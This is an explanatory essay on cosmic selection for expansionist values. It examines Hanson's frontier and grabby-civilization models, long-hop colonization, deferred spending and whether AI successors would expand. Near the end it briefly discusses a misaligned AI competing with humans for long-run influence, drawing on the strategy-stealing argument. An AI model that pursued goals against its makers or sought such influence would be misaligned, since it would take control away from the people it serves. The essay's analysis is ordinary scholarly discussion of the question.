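# Selection for expansionist values, and whether AI successor civilizations would expand across space

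## What the selection argument claims

According to the selection argument, if there are many civilizations, they will probably differ in how keen they are to spread between stars. Some will stay home, some will spread slowly, and perhaps a few will expand as fast as physics allows. Given enough time, the fastest will hold nearly all settled space, however rare they were at the start. Many writers add that the fastest will be machines. In that case, most of the settled universe would belong to *AI successor civilizations*, meaning civilizations in which artificial systems make the main decisions, whether or not those systems serve their builders' aims.

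The reasoning grew out of the Fermi paradox. The Galaxy has something like 100 billion stars and has had about ten billion years to produce space travellers, yet none seems to have reached Earth. In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart concluded that no other spacefaring civilization exists in the Milky Way, since a single one would have had ample time to fill it. One can reject that conclusion and still accept its underlying idea that who controls a galaxy depends on its most expansionist inhabitants and hardly at all on its typical ones.

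### Loud, quiet and grabby

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) divides aliens into two kinds. *Loud* civilizations expand fast, last long and visibly change the volumes of space they hold. *Quiet* civilizations are all the others, including those that never leave home. A civilization that settled half the Galaxy without visibly changing it would also count as quiet.

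A *grabby* civilization expands fast, lasts long, visibly changes the space it holds and prevents new civilizations from arising there. In the model that Hanson and colleagues build, all grabby civilizations expand at the same speed until they meet, and none dies unless another displaces it. Most of their paper is about why humanity has appeared so early in the history of the universe, but its treatment of non-grabby civilizations is more relevant here. One in R of these becomes grabby, and the model assumes that the rest have little effect on the cosmos. Nobody knows R, though a Twitter poll by one of the four authors gave a median of about 2.5 for humanity. On the paper's middle estimates, R has to exceed 10,000 before we should expect even one other civilization in our galaxy's past.

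Hanson and colleagues expect some civilizations to expand because, in Earth's history, species, cultures and organizations have tended to move into empty territory whenever they could, and repeated rounds of expansion have favoured whatever behaviour helps with colonizing. They add that individual motives are "mostly irrelevant" to such effects. They grant that the chance of any one civilization expanding may be tiny, but argue that the few exceptions would matter disproportionately.

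### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Civilizations, or factions within one, differ in how much they expand.
2. The differences persist.
3. Faster expanders end up holding more space.
4. So most settled space ends up under expansionist values.
5. Machines carry out the expansion.

Hart gave the best-known defence of the claim that civilizations differ. A reason for staying home can explain the absence of alien visitors only if it holds for every species at every stage of its history. A lack of interest in travel might well explain why the inhabitants of Vega III (Hart's example) did not visit Earth in 600,000 BC, but it would also have to explain why they did not come in 599,000 BC or 598,000 BC, and why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues,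 2014) uses the term "monocultural fallacy" for explanations that attribute one habit to all aliens, such as avoiding travel or disappearing into computer simulations. Such an explanation is much harder to defend if there are thousands of species than if there have only ever been three or four. Wright and colleagues acknowledge this, although they count rarity as a point in Hart's favour.

The observation that cultures change is also a problem for the claim that differences persist, since a civilization that can start expanding can also stop. Gros makes this objection in *Expanding Advanced Civilizations in the Universe*, arguing that the usual reading of the Fermi paradox rests on an ad hoc assumption that a civilization once dedicated to expansion remains so forever. Without that assumption, a stable population of expanding civilizations could exist in the Galaxy right now.

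The standard reply is that a change of values in one place does not stop colonists who have already left from another. Hanson and colleagues say that without coordination over a wide area, local halts rarely stop a spread on large scales. This seems right about territory, but it gives less support to the conclusion about values. Colonists may take a region because they are expansionist, then lose those values and still hold the region for a billion years. In that case, most settled space would belong to descendants of expanders who now want something else entirely.

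A civilization that holds space also may not have expansionist values. If every civilization that seriously tries to expand faces the same physical speed limit, being more eager to expand gains it very little territory. And a civilization with quite different values might expand at full speed first and use the resources for those values later (*deferred spending*), so we could infer little about what it ultimately cares about from how fast it expands.

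The premise about machines is the first that would not hold equally well for people in ships. Ivliev (2026) makes the basic case for it in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, arguing that a biological colony has to bring life support, medicine, heavy shielding and a functioning society, while a machine seed can be small and lie dormant, and many seeds can fail without ruining the project. But the premise does not require the machines to make the decisions. A fleet of probes under human orders would satisfy it, even though the civilization that sent them would not be an AI successor.

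### A filter is not yet evolution

People use the word "selection" for two different processes here, and the argument is much safer with one than with the other.

Selection for expansion requires only that civilizations differ in whether they expand. Suppose 1,000 civilizations arise in one galaxy, 999 stay in their home systems, and one expands. If the expander settles V systems, its share of all settled systems is V/(V + 999). That share reaches half at 999 systems, which occupy only a small part of the galaxy, and 99.9% at a million. If the expander eventually takes every unclaimed star in a galaxy of 100 billion, the other 999 civilizations together hold about one system in a hundred million.

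Their absence also delays the process only slightly relative to the Galaxy's age of about ten billion years. On the figures in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013), a thousand civilizations travelling at a tenth of light speed could colonize the Galaxy in roughly 20,000 years, and a single one could do it in roughly two million.

The filter works only if at least one civilization expands. If each of the 1,000 civilizations has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of expanding, there is a 37% chance that none does. The chances also may not be independent. If interstellar travel is too hard, or some technology destroys every civilization that discovers it, all 1,000 face the same obstacle. The monoculture objection doesn't apply to such obstacles, because physics is the same for every culture.

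The selection in this example does not involve descent. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, illustrates this kind of selection with stars. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be visible in tonight's sky, so the visible stars are a selected group. But new stars do not copy the long-lived ones, and stars never become better designed for burning. He calls this a "once-off winnowing".

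Evolution needs inheritance and many generations as well. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin's classic conditions: individuals vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Arthur also shows how much inheritance adds. Take a combination lock with 23 letter wheels and one correct phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels at random once a second should expect to wait about 10^25 years for the phrase to come up. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the wait is about ten minutes. (The expected number of tries is 26^23 in the one case and at most about 23 × 26 = 598 in the other.)

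Filtering can only select among the values that civilizations happened to start with, but evolution can produce, step by step, values that none of them had, such as indifference to everything except reaching the next star. The evolutionary prediction is much more alarming and needs far stronger support.

Lewontin's conditions do not mention biology, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) applies them to legal systems, languages and car designs, all of which vary, get passed on and succeed to different degrees. Yudkowsky's complaint about reasoning of this sort is that it leaves out the quantities. He uses an equation due to George Price:

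change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

A trait becomes more common in the next generation to the extent that its bearers out-reproduce others, provided that offspring inherit it. Corporations compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new companies, but the new companies do not resemble their parents very closely. If the resemblance disappears after four generations, the effects of selection can never accumulate over more than four generations.

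His other example is more relevant here. Tiny self-copying machines could carry encrypted instructions, so that one flipped bit would scramble the whole text. Copying errors would then produce junk rather than slightly different machines. With almost no heritable variation, there is almost no covariance, so the machines multiply without evolving. Designers could presumably do the same for a *self-replicating probe*, an uncrewed craft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination.

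This would not stop the filter, though. A commenter on the essay pointed out that big results do not require complicated new adaptations, since one self-copying machine with a broken off-switch is enough to start a runaway process. The commenter added that in Robin Hanson's model of colonists racing at the frontier (the outer edge of settled space, where star systems go to whoever arrives first), a type that was very rare at the beginning can likewise dominate after a single step of selection.

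### Between civilizations and within one

According to the Grabby Values Selection Thesis, some values are more conducive to expansion than others, so, other things being equal, we should expect those values to be over-represented among the civilizations or AI systems that control the most. Stated this way, the thesis is close to a truism, and the dispute is over how large the effect is.

The thesis comes in two forms. In selection *between* civilizations, those with more expansionist values end up with more territory. This is essentially the filter with the thousand civilizations. In selection *within* a civilization, the more expansionist factions or colonies gain a growing share of the whole. Evolution in the full sense can occur here, because colonies establish further colonies.

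Arthur gives the standard equation for the share p of a variant that has an advantage s per generation: dp/dt = sp(1 − p). With an advantage of 3%, a faction that starts with 0.1% of the population reaches 99.9% in about 460 generations. If colonists move ten light-years at a time, an arbitrary but reasonable figure, a lineage that crosses the 100,000 light-years of the Galaxy founds about 10,000 colonies in succession, so there seem to be plenty of generations for selection to act. Inheritance is more doubtful, because the equation holds only if daughter colonies keep their founders' values hundreds of times in a row. The equation also assumes a well-mixed population, and the population of a moving frontier is not well mixed.

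Selection within a civilization is potentially the stronger of the two forms because it can repeat across thousands of colonies, whereas each civilization starts only once. It is also the form that a civilization could stop, through *lock-in*, a state in which its values or institutions stay fixed for a very long time. If lock-in comes before the expansionist factions have gained much ground, every colony carries the same values and Price's covariance is zero. Only selection between civilizations then remains, because civilizations may lock in different values, and one that has fixed on expansion still gains the territory if its neighbour has fixed on staying home. If lock-in comes late, it merely preserves whatever the competition within the civilization has already produced.

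### What machines would want

An *aligned* AI pursues what its makers or principals (the people it acts for) want, and a *misaligned* AI pursues something else. Either kind might or might not expand across space. An aligned AI might settle a galaxy on behalf of ambitious makers, and a misaligned one might care only about what happens inside a single building.

An agent pursues *final* goals for their own sake and *instrumental* goals only as a means to other goals. An AI whose final goal is to prove theorems has no interest in stars as such, but it may still want them for the energy to run its computers.

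*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues against expecting machines to be conquerors. Animals compete for food and mates, so natural selection gave them a drive to acquire resources and keep rivals away from them. Human ambition for wealth and power has the same origin. People select AI for being useful, and reasoning ability alone does not bring a desire for power. This is a decent reason to doubt that AI would start out with domination as a final goal. It does not apply to the theorem-prover, which would seek stars only as a means to another goal. It also does not rule out a drive to expand emerging later, because if machines come to copy themselves and compete for star systems, they will be under the same kind of selection that, on this account, gave animals their drive to acquire resources.

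Ivliev reports an argument by Sergey Popov that civilizations will hand their largest decisions to AI, and that a rational AI would see little point in large-scale expansion if the motives for it are prestige and romance. Ivliev accepts that AI changes the decision but thinks it would find sober reasons to expand, such as spreading risk, making observations and preserving knowledge. Hart's problem also applies to Popov's argument, since every such AI would have to accept the reasoning and keep accepting it.

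Three questions remain. The first is how strong the selection is, which depends on how much speed a civilization gives up by caring about anything besides expansion and on how faithfully colonies inherit their founders' values. The second is whether AI, aligned or misaligned, would tend to expand. The third is whether any civilization can opt out of the competition. Hart's Vegans could stay at home for as long as they liked, but if even one neighbour chose to expand, that neighbour would take the stars. Restraint changes who holds the Galaxy only if everyone able to leave chooses to stay, and keeps choosing to.

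## Models of selection at a moving frontier

How strongly a frontier selects against other values depends on how long colonies stop, how far they jump, and how much of what they own goes into the next launch. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) tried to work this out using economics. He was unhappy with astronomers' social theories. Carl Sagan and William Newman expected only peaceful societies to last long enough to settle much of the Galaxy, while others thought life naturally fills every niche. Hanson wanted a prediction that did not depend on guessing what most aliens are like. In a 1999 post, *Burning Cosmic Commons*, he reported that the journal *Icarus* had asked him to revise and resubmit the paper, and in 2021 he and his co-authors still cited it as a preprint.

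### Seeds and oases

Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered *oases*, which could be stars or anything else rich in usable matter and energy. A *seed* lands at an oasis and grows into a colony, which later launches its own seeds. Many seeds die on the way. An oasis goes to whichever seed lands first, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to an empty star against colonists travelling at a large fraction of light speed.

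The central quantity is the number of live seeds that one colony can deliver to the next region:

G = R(T − x/v) / (C · A(bx))

- G is the expected number of seeds that arrive alive.
- x is the length of the hop, and v is the speed of the seeds in flight.
- T is the time from one landing to the next, which makes it the length of a generation. The flight takes x/v, and the colony has the rest, s = T − x/v, to grow at its oasis.
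- R(s) is what a colony can spend on seeds after s years, once it has paid the fixed cost of a launcher.
- C is the cost of one more seed. It depends on the seed's speed and on its *hardness*, meaning how well it withstands the trip.
- A is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one, on average, to survive. The factor b sets how dangerous each light-year is for a seed of a given speed and hardness.

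R/C is the number of seeds launched, and dividing it by A gives the number that survive. At the edge of settlement, almost every oasis is free, and each survivor founds a colony. Further back, G has to be multiplied by Q, the chance that the target is still free when the seed arrives.

A lineage advances x light-years every T years. Colonists can vary the hop, the timing, the speed and the hardness, and the frontier condition is:

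maximize x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

Suppose that each colony at the edge delivers more than one surviving seed on average. Some colonists could then leave slightly earlier, or aim slightly farther, and still more than replace themselves. If any do, their descendants grow in number while moving ahead of the slower colonists, and they form a new edge. This continues until leaving any earlier would mean dying out. The process requires only that some colonists happen to leave early and that their descendants do the same, not that anyone wants to expand fastest.

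### A worked example

Hanson keeps these functions general. The numbers below are illustrative and are not his.

Suppose a colony's resources grow with the cube of its age, R = (s/10 years)^3, and each seed takes one unit of resources to build (C = 1). The colony then has enough for one seed after 10 years, eight after 20 and 27 after 30. Seeds fly at half the speed of light. Let A = e^(x/10 light-years), so the odds of survival fall by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 10 light-years.

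A colony that stays s years before launching seeds to a distance of x light-years replaces itself if (s/10)^3 = e^(x/10), which gives s = 10e^(x/30). The flight takes 2x years, so a generation lasts T = 2x + 10e^(x/30) years. The front's speed, x/T, is greatest at x = 30 light-years. At that distance, the colony stays for 10e years, about 27, and launches e^3 seeds, about 20, of which one survives. A generation takes about 87 years, and the front moves at about 0.344c, where c is the speed of light.

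Other colonists might make the same 30-light-year hops but leave at different times:

| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Survivors per colony | Speed of advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 64 | 3.2 | 0.300c |
| 30 | 27 | 1.3 | 0.333c |
| 27.2 | 20.1 | 1.0 | 0.344c |
| 25 | 15.6 | 0.8 | 0.353c |

Colonists who stay 40 years before moving on triple their numbers every generation, but those who leave after 30 years still overtake them at the frontier. Those who leave after 25 years spread faster than everyone else for a while, but each generation is 22% smaller than the one before, so less than 1% of the lineage is left after 20 hops.

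A colony that always spends half its resources on other things, perhaps art or a comfortable life, in effect needs twice the resources for each seed, so C = 2. The best hop is still 30 light-years, but the colony needs 34 years instead of 27 to gather enough resources for its 20 seeds. It advances at about 0.318c, which is 7.5% slower.

Seven years seems a short delay for a colony that devotes half its resources to things other than expansion. The delay is short because the colony is growing quickly when it leaves, and because the 60-year flight takes the same time however the colony uses its resources. But its lineage loses another seven years at every hop. After about a dozen hops it is a full generation behind a lineage devoted entirely to expansion, and by the time the faster lineage has travelled 100,000 light-years, the slower one is 7,500 light-years behind. A lineage that devotes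 only 1% to other things loses about a month per hop, so it needs some 950 hops, or nearly 30,000 light-years, to fall one generation behind.

The 7.5% depends heavily on the growth curve. If resources grew only in proportion to a colony's age, the half-spender would be 37% slower by the same calculation.

### What the fastest colonists do

At a stable leading edge, on average only one of the seeds from each oasis survives to found a colony. Colonies there grow enormously between landing and launch, but deaths in flight cancel nearly all of that growth. Hanson therefore finds that selection favors tough seeds. If the risk per light-year is constant, halving it reduces the number of seeds needed to its square root, so a million seeds with half the risk can replace a trillion ordinary ones.

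Hanson shows that, with a constant risk per light-year, colonists launch only after growth at their oasis has begun to slow. Each extra year at home produces more seeds, and more seeds allow a longer hop. While the percentage growth rate is rising, the coming year would add more distance to the hop than the average year so far, so it makes sense to wait. Colonists should launch when the coming year would add only the average distance, which in the worked example happens when growth has fallen to 11% a year.

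Hanson applies this to the Solar System. If the first human colonists behaved like frontier colonists, they would not leave in earnest until economic growth slowed, reversing the long historical trend towards faster growth. So a civilization that is still at home may have expansionist values but an economy that is growing too fast for it to leave.

The fastest colonists are also extremely patient. Far from the origin, the wave of settlement keeps its shape as it moves, and the value of a landing depends only on how far it is ahead of or behind the front. A project that yields returns in 100,000 years is therefore worth as much as one that yields them today, provided its beneficiaries are then equally close to the front. Colonists do discount returns that fall behind the wave. Hanson calls this "infinite patience", and it seems at odds with the image of frontier settlers as locusts. Carl Shulman's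 reply to Hanson relies on deferred spending, which requires much the same patience.

### What the front leaves behind

Colonies never stay at the frontier for long, because small accidents of timing push most lineages back. On average, each generation is larger than the last and further behind. In the 1998 model, the colonies that fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, so they want to catch up with the frontier and have little interest in building anything lasting where they are.

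As a result, they leave a good deal unused. When most oases have owners, a seed's chance of finding a free one drops, and at some point launching stops being worthwhile. A colony that can afford at most 1,000 seeds needs a better than 1-in-1,000 chance with each. This proves that some oases stay empty, though not that many do: if seeds picked their targets at random, the bound would still allow 99.9% to fill. (The constant risk of the worked example cannot hold back here. Hanson notes that a risk-neutral seed would then always prefer flying on to landing somewhere crowded, and no seed would ever land.)

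Resources that are slow to exploit are probably the larger part of what colonists leave behind. Colonists in a hurry take only what supports rapid growth, which in the worked example means at least 11% a year. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He thought this might explain how colonists could have passed the Solar System long ago without touching it. Collecting most of a star's light may take too long to be worth the effort. Hanson never estimates what fraction of the commons colonists would use up, and his equations are compatible with a very small one.

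Hanson named slower waves of colonists with different preferences as perhaps the paper's most serious omission. Such a wave could live on what the first one ignored. He calculates that a second wave from the same origin would reach substantially less than half the first wave's volume only if it moved at substantially less than 79% of the first wave's speed, since volume is proportional to the cube of speed. The half-spenders in the worked example, at 92.5% of the leaders' speed, would follow them across about four-fifths of the volume.

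### The 2008 revision

Hanson returned to the model in a 2008 book chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, about how humanity's descendants might live in a million years. He gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of those descendants.

In the chapter's model, colonists at the leading edge behave much as before. They follow nearly identical strategies, because anyone with a noticeably slower one has dropped out, and they put few resources into luxuries instead of growth or speed. Those who fall behind come to love risk, and prefer a gamble between a very fast trip and a very slow one to a reliable middling speed. They also find worse oases and more competition, so they send more seeds, over shorter distances and at lower speeds, and invest more in defence.

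The chapter also allows for cooperation. Hanson describes "threads", groups of colonists along one path of settlement who keep outsiders away and avoid sending two seeds to the same oasis. Threads that do this well gain a growing share of the front. So competition at the frontier can favor cooperation, at least locally, as well as speed.

His largest change concerns the region behind the front, which was mostly deserted in the 1998 version but is populated and active in the 2008 one. Hanson points out that colonists could leave a tiny fraction of their resources behind and still stay competitive for a long time. A few people who remain at each oasis and give up on the race will soon develop it. If people remain at only a few oases, they can resettle the neighbouring ones. They can also keep what they have, since Hanson assumes that capturing even a moderately developed oasis takes more resources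 than the oasis is worth.

This is a problem for the argument that most settled space ends up under expansionist values. In this version, most of the space is behind the front and is held by those who stopped racing. Selection at the front works weakly against leaving anyone behind, so Hanson says that colonists who do so act "in defiance of that selection", for reasons that may be fairly arbitrary. The stay-behinds descend from the winners of the race and may inherit some of their tastes, but the race is little guide to what they want to do with a star once they have settled there. Hanson grants that local competition might eventually favour some kinds of stay-behind over others, but does not attempt to say which.

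The 2021 model of grabby civilizations by Hanson and colleagues keeps the stop, develop and launch cycle from the 1998 paper, but its civilizations hold and visibly change whatever they settle. Under the 1998 model, humanity could be living in a region that colonists crossed long ago. The 2021 model rules this out because we would see the changes. The two models have a similar moving edge but differ almost completely in what lies behind it. The 2008 model, in which the interior is full, is closer to the 2021 model, though a region full of settlers is not necessarily visible. None of this work derives what the settlers behind the front would value.

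### What the race requires

In Hanson's model, all colonists have the same preferences and technology. He solves for how they behave once selection has finished but does not simulate the process, so the model does not estimate how many generations it takes. Whether selection reaches that endpoint depends on several assumptions.

Lewontin's conditions for selection apply here too. Without variation in colonists' values, the front would move at the speed the founders preferred, and without inheritance, colonies could differ in speed but would not pass those differences on to the colonies they founded. Hanson cites a 1984 computer simulation by William Bainbridge in which selection appeared across relatively small distances.

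Selection requires that colonies be free to act on their values. If a central authority could set the speed of every launch, its preferences, rather than selection, would determine how fast colonies spread. Hanson thinks such control becomes infeasible once enough varied colonists are far enough away and moving fast.

Selection can only have much effect if the front has room to expand. If neighbouring civilizations started close together, their waves would collide early, and the original colonists' values would still dominate. This may be the easiest condition to meet, since Hanson and colleagues estimate that each grabby civilization ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

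The rule that the first to arrive keeps the oasis has two parts. First, nobody owns a star in advance. If colonists could stake enforceable claims to stars they had not reached, a slow civilization could keep its share and nobody would need to hurry. Second, an owner is safe once settled. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, also assumes this, reasoning that a settler facing defeat could destroy the resources and leave the invader with a loss. If invasion took few resources, large and rich populations in the interior could take oases from the pioneers, and speed would matter less. Hanson observes that in recent times humans living well behind frontiers have competed effectively with frontier people, but he sets this aside by assuming that neighbouring oases gain little from being developed together.

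Eagerness to expand is an advantage only if technology has also stopped improving. Otherwise, those who wait would again do better, because their faster ships would overtake the ones that left earlier. Sandberg calculates that on a journey of a billion light-years at close to light speed, a speed increase of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay.

The time a civilization takes to fill a region after its front arrives may matter as well as its speed. S. Jay Olson's *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) includes this delay when comparing strategies by the volume they finally control. A strategy with both a higher speed and a shorter delay always wins. When one strategy is slightly faster and the other has a shorter delay, the ranking can change over time. Olson's example compares expansion at 0.5c and a 10-million-year delay with expansion at 0.52c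 and a 100-million-year delay.

*Virulence as a Model for Interplanetary and Interstellar Colonisation* (2013) treats civilizations as organisms living on a host. In repeated simulations of a synthetic Milky Way, some civilizations exploit their surroundings like parasites, while others live with them on mutually beneficial terms. The parasites eventually do better if interstellar colonization is fast enough. Otherwise the gentler civilizations do better, much as gentler strategies do on remote islands. The paper concludes that the gentler strategy probably dominates, because reaching the required speed takes so much energy per ton. This argument is less persuasive for machines than for crewed ships. Sandberg mentions proposed payloads from 500 tons down to less than a millionth of a gram, and the energy needed per ton hardly matters for a 30-gram probe.

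### Long hops leave few generations

The most damaging objection to Hanson's evolutionary story is that colonization may proceed in long hops. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a star-spanning civilization could begin settling the entire reachable universe with relative ease. A single solar system would send self-replicating probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and the probes would then repeat the process for the stars within each one. A colony on the far side of the reachable universe could therefore be only two launches from home. Sandberg contrasts this with Hanson's story because longer hops leave fewer generations for evolutionary pressure to act on.

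In the worked example, the best hop is always three times the distance over which the odds of survival fall by a factor of e. If that distance is 10 light-years, the best hop is 30 light-years. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide then takes about 3,300 generations, and the half-spenders arrive about 24,000 years after the leaders. If the distance is 10,000 light-years, the best hop is 30,000 light-years, the crossing takes three or four generations, and the half-spenders arrive 24 years after the leaders. Longer hops therefore leave fewer generations for evolution to occur and nearly eliminate the leaders' advantage.

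Hanson's 2008 chapter rules this out by assuming that no seed can travel a million light-years reliably and rapidly in one voyage, and that frequent stops are the fastest way to go far. Whether he is right depends on engineering and dust. Sandberg finds that a modest number of spare probes is enough to cover the risk from dust up to some characteristic distance, beyond which the number required rises very steeply. That distance depends on the probe's design and on the number of large grains in interstellar space, which is uncertain. By his rough scaling, a probe that crosses the whole plane of the Milky Way can be expected to hit a grain at least 7,000 times wider than the typical grain it meets over the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

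Even where stops help, a few may be enough. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, so the probe can travel farther if it stops and accelerates again. At half the speed of light, stopping once every billion years extends a probe's reach by 86%, compared with 90% for stopping continuously. A lineage that launches only once every billion years would have few generations for selection to act on.

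Sandberg's physics also limits how much speed a group can gain by sacrificing more resources. Suppose a group turns a fraction f of its resources into probes and converts the rest perfectly into launch energy. The probes then travel at c√(1 − f²). Using half the resources for energy gives 0.87c, and using 90% gives 0.995c, so the additional 40% of resources adds less than 15% to the speed. Dust and heating then impose limits that more energy cannot overcome, although heavier shielding can raise them. Sandberg concludes that large-scale settlement need not waste significant resources, with the caveat that bad ground rules set before the settlers lose contact could still cause major waste. Another exception is a race in which everyone has already reached the speed limit. Competitors may then launch extra probes to improve their odds of winning, which can use up any amount of material.

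With few generations, competition shifts back to the home system. When two groups start together and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins, since it can send the same probes to the same places slightly faster. The weaker group's best hope is surprise or a mistake by the stronger one. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources spends them all on a direct flight to a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. The weaker group would reach only 0.55c on a direct flight and take 361 years. If it first settles nearby systems and pools their resources, it can arrive in 214 years. It has to spend at least 7 years gathering resources, and no more than 40. This strategy adds about one generation of local colonies, far fewer than the thousands in a short-hop race.

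*Relativistic Colonization*, a forum post written partly in response to Armstrong and Sandberg, proposes a way that evolution could still occur during intergalactic colonization. Its probes gather material and copy themselves in flight, and each hosts a society that does research and competes with its neighbours for speed. There could then be any number of generations between one galaxy and the next, and the competitors would burn much of the matter they passed. But as a commenter pointed out, a probe near light speed must bring any matter it collects up to its own speed. Going from 0.99c to 0.999c takes about three and a half times the kinetic energy for less than 1% more speed, and a detour to refuel could easily lose more time than the extra speed saves. The author replied that probes could keep their average above 0.9c by refuelling rarely, and that they would compete to make the fewest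 stops. If so, competition pushes colonists towards longer hops, and so towards the conditions in which the selection Hanson describes would be weakest.

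## How much of a handicap other values carry

A race for territory favors expansionist values only if civilizations with other values have to expand more slowly. The half-spenders in the worked example fell 7.5% behind because they used resources for art and comfort at every stop, but they could have postponed that spending.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

The reply to Hanson based on deferred spending compares two neighbouring civilizations that start colonizing an otherwise empty region at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to enlarge their territory as fast as possible, and the lives they create contain little happiness or a great deal of misery. If the Locusts were certain to take nearly everything, the Eudaimonians' values would make little difference to the universe. If the two split the region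 evenly and without waste, the outcome would be half as good, by Eudaimonian standards, as the Eudaimonians owning everything.

The Eudaimonians' best plan is to behave like Locusts until their probes reach the most distant galaxies available, and only then start producing welfare.

This plan would slow them very little. Any self-replicating probe needs engines, fuel, shielding, a factory and an AI to run them, along with star charts and a technical library that might take up many exabytes (billions of gigabytes). Instructions about what to do after the race might add one part in a billion to that data. They could describe the final goal in full, or simply require the probe to obey orders that will follow behind the front. The rest of the probe probably outweighs its data storage many times over, so the extra instructions might slow it by only one part in a trillion. These fractions are guesses,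 but the slowdown could be a thousand times larger and still be tiny.

The distance lost is the penalty multiplied by the distance travelled. The table gives the loss for a journey of 10 billion light-years. Its last column gives the width of the region that the slower civilization would keep if its home were 10 light-years from its rival's.

| Speed penalty | Distance behind after 10 billion light-years | Width of the slower side's region |
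|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | 10 trillion light-years |
| 1 in a billion | 10 light-years | 10 billion light-years |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 light-years | 10 million light-years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 million light-years | 10,000 light-years |

For probes moving at almost the speed of light, a lag of 0.01 light-years is a delay of less than four days. A lag of 10 million light-years is more than the typical gap between large galaxies (Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away), so the Locusts would be whole galaxies ahead.

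If both civilizations started from the same place and every flight arrived on schedule, a civilization with a four-day lead would win every distant star. But stars are unevenly spaced, dust destroys some probes, and some factories take longer to build than others. If these irregularities typically shift arrivals by 1,000 years, a four-day lead makes almost no difference, and each side gets about half the distant stars. A civilization with a 10,000-year lead would still win nearly all of them.

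The last column leaves out these accidents and shows how much protection distance alone gives. If the two homes are s light-years apart, both sides launch together and each star goes to whoever arrives first, then a civilization with a small speed penalty p keeps a sphere about s/p light-years wide. With a penalty of one part in a trillion, that sphere is far wider than the region either side could ever reach, so they divide the reachable galaxies almost equally. With a penalty of one part in a million, the Locusts surround their neighbour and take everything outside a sphere 10 million light-years wide.

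If the homes are instead 100 million light-years apart, even a penalty of 1 in 1,000 gives a sphere 100 billion light-years wide. So a handicap that would ruin a faction competing with its neighbours could be harmless to a civilization competing with distant aliens.

### Why cosmic expansion limits selection

If unclaimed galaxies went on forever, any speed penalty would eventually be decisive. The slower side would keep its sphere, but its share of all settled space would shrink toward zero.

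In our universe, galaxies recede from one another, and more distant ones recede faster, so a probe launched today can catch only those within some billions of light-years. This limit puts the table's dividing line at a penalty of roughly one in a billion for neighbours 10 light-years apart. According to *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, astronomers will also be able to observe less and less of the universe if a cosmological constant (a fixed energy of empty space that speeds up cosmic expansion) dominates it.

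The limit on travel also weakens the case for burning resources. Locust machines that had fallen behind the front would keep trying to help the expansion. They might take apart whole solar systems to build rockets with a one-in-10-trillion chance of catching up, or dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes whose observations let the pioneers travel a trillionth faster. The Eudaimonians would join in early on, wherever the extra territory was worth more than the resources it took. They would stop as the unclaimed galaxies ran out, because burning the last oases would win no further colonies.

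Still, each time the Eudaimonians decline to burn a star for a small gain in speed, the Locusts can take that gain. Deferring spending removes most of the handicap only if such gains are negligible compared with the effects of ordinary accidents.

### Patience, defence and motive

Hanson largely accepts this argument. He agrees that a group with a large share of the early frontier could end up with a large share of the resources that nobody burns. To do so, it would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else and use each oasis only once that oasis was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. But he adds that this takes "a lot of foresight and self-control".

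The answer to Hanson is that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. That argument is fairly convincing for machines. Hanson's condition about the early frontier is harder to answer, because deferring spending lets a group keep its share but does not help a group that starts with almost nothing.

Defence could make the deferral permanent. If holding an oasis takes everything it produces, nothing will ever be left for welfare. Attacks probably take a lot of resources because stars are so far apart, but a lasting threat could still spoil very slow plans, such as storing energy for trillions of years until the universe is colder and computation takes less energy. A threatened colony could instead run its computations straight away and give up some of the gain from waiting. Deferral also fails if the instructions mutate on the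 way, although error-correcting codes make digital copying far more reliable than biological reproduction.

The people who pay for the first launch may have reason to include the instructions even though they will never see the results. The launch may require a huge mobilization of resources, and it is hard to rally people around a swarm that does nothing except spread, so having other values might even be an advantage at this stage. Probes that eventually do something else can offer their backers scientific information, a buffer against alien colonists and, within one galaxy, even raw materials. Machines could send home a mass comparable to Jupiter's on slow orbits over many millions of years, using only a moderate part of it as fusion fuel.

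### Copying a rival's strategy

Deferred spending is one case of a more general idea, which Paul Christiano applies to AI in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Christiano credits Jessica Taylor with the argument that, by symmetry, if the humans split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans should keep 99% of the total.

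The argument works only if humans can copy what the AI does. The strategy-stealing assumption is that, for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains it a similar amount of *flexible influence*, meaning influence it can decide how to use later. The Eudaimonians use such a strategy when they follow the Locusts' plan and change only the last step.

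Favouring partners who share one's values works better when those values are common, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority but not vice versa.

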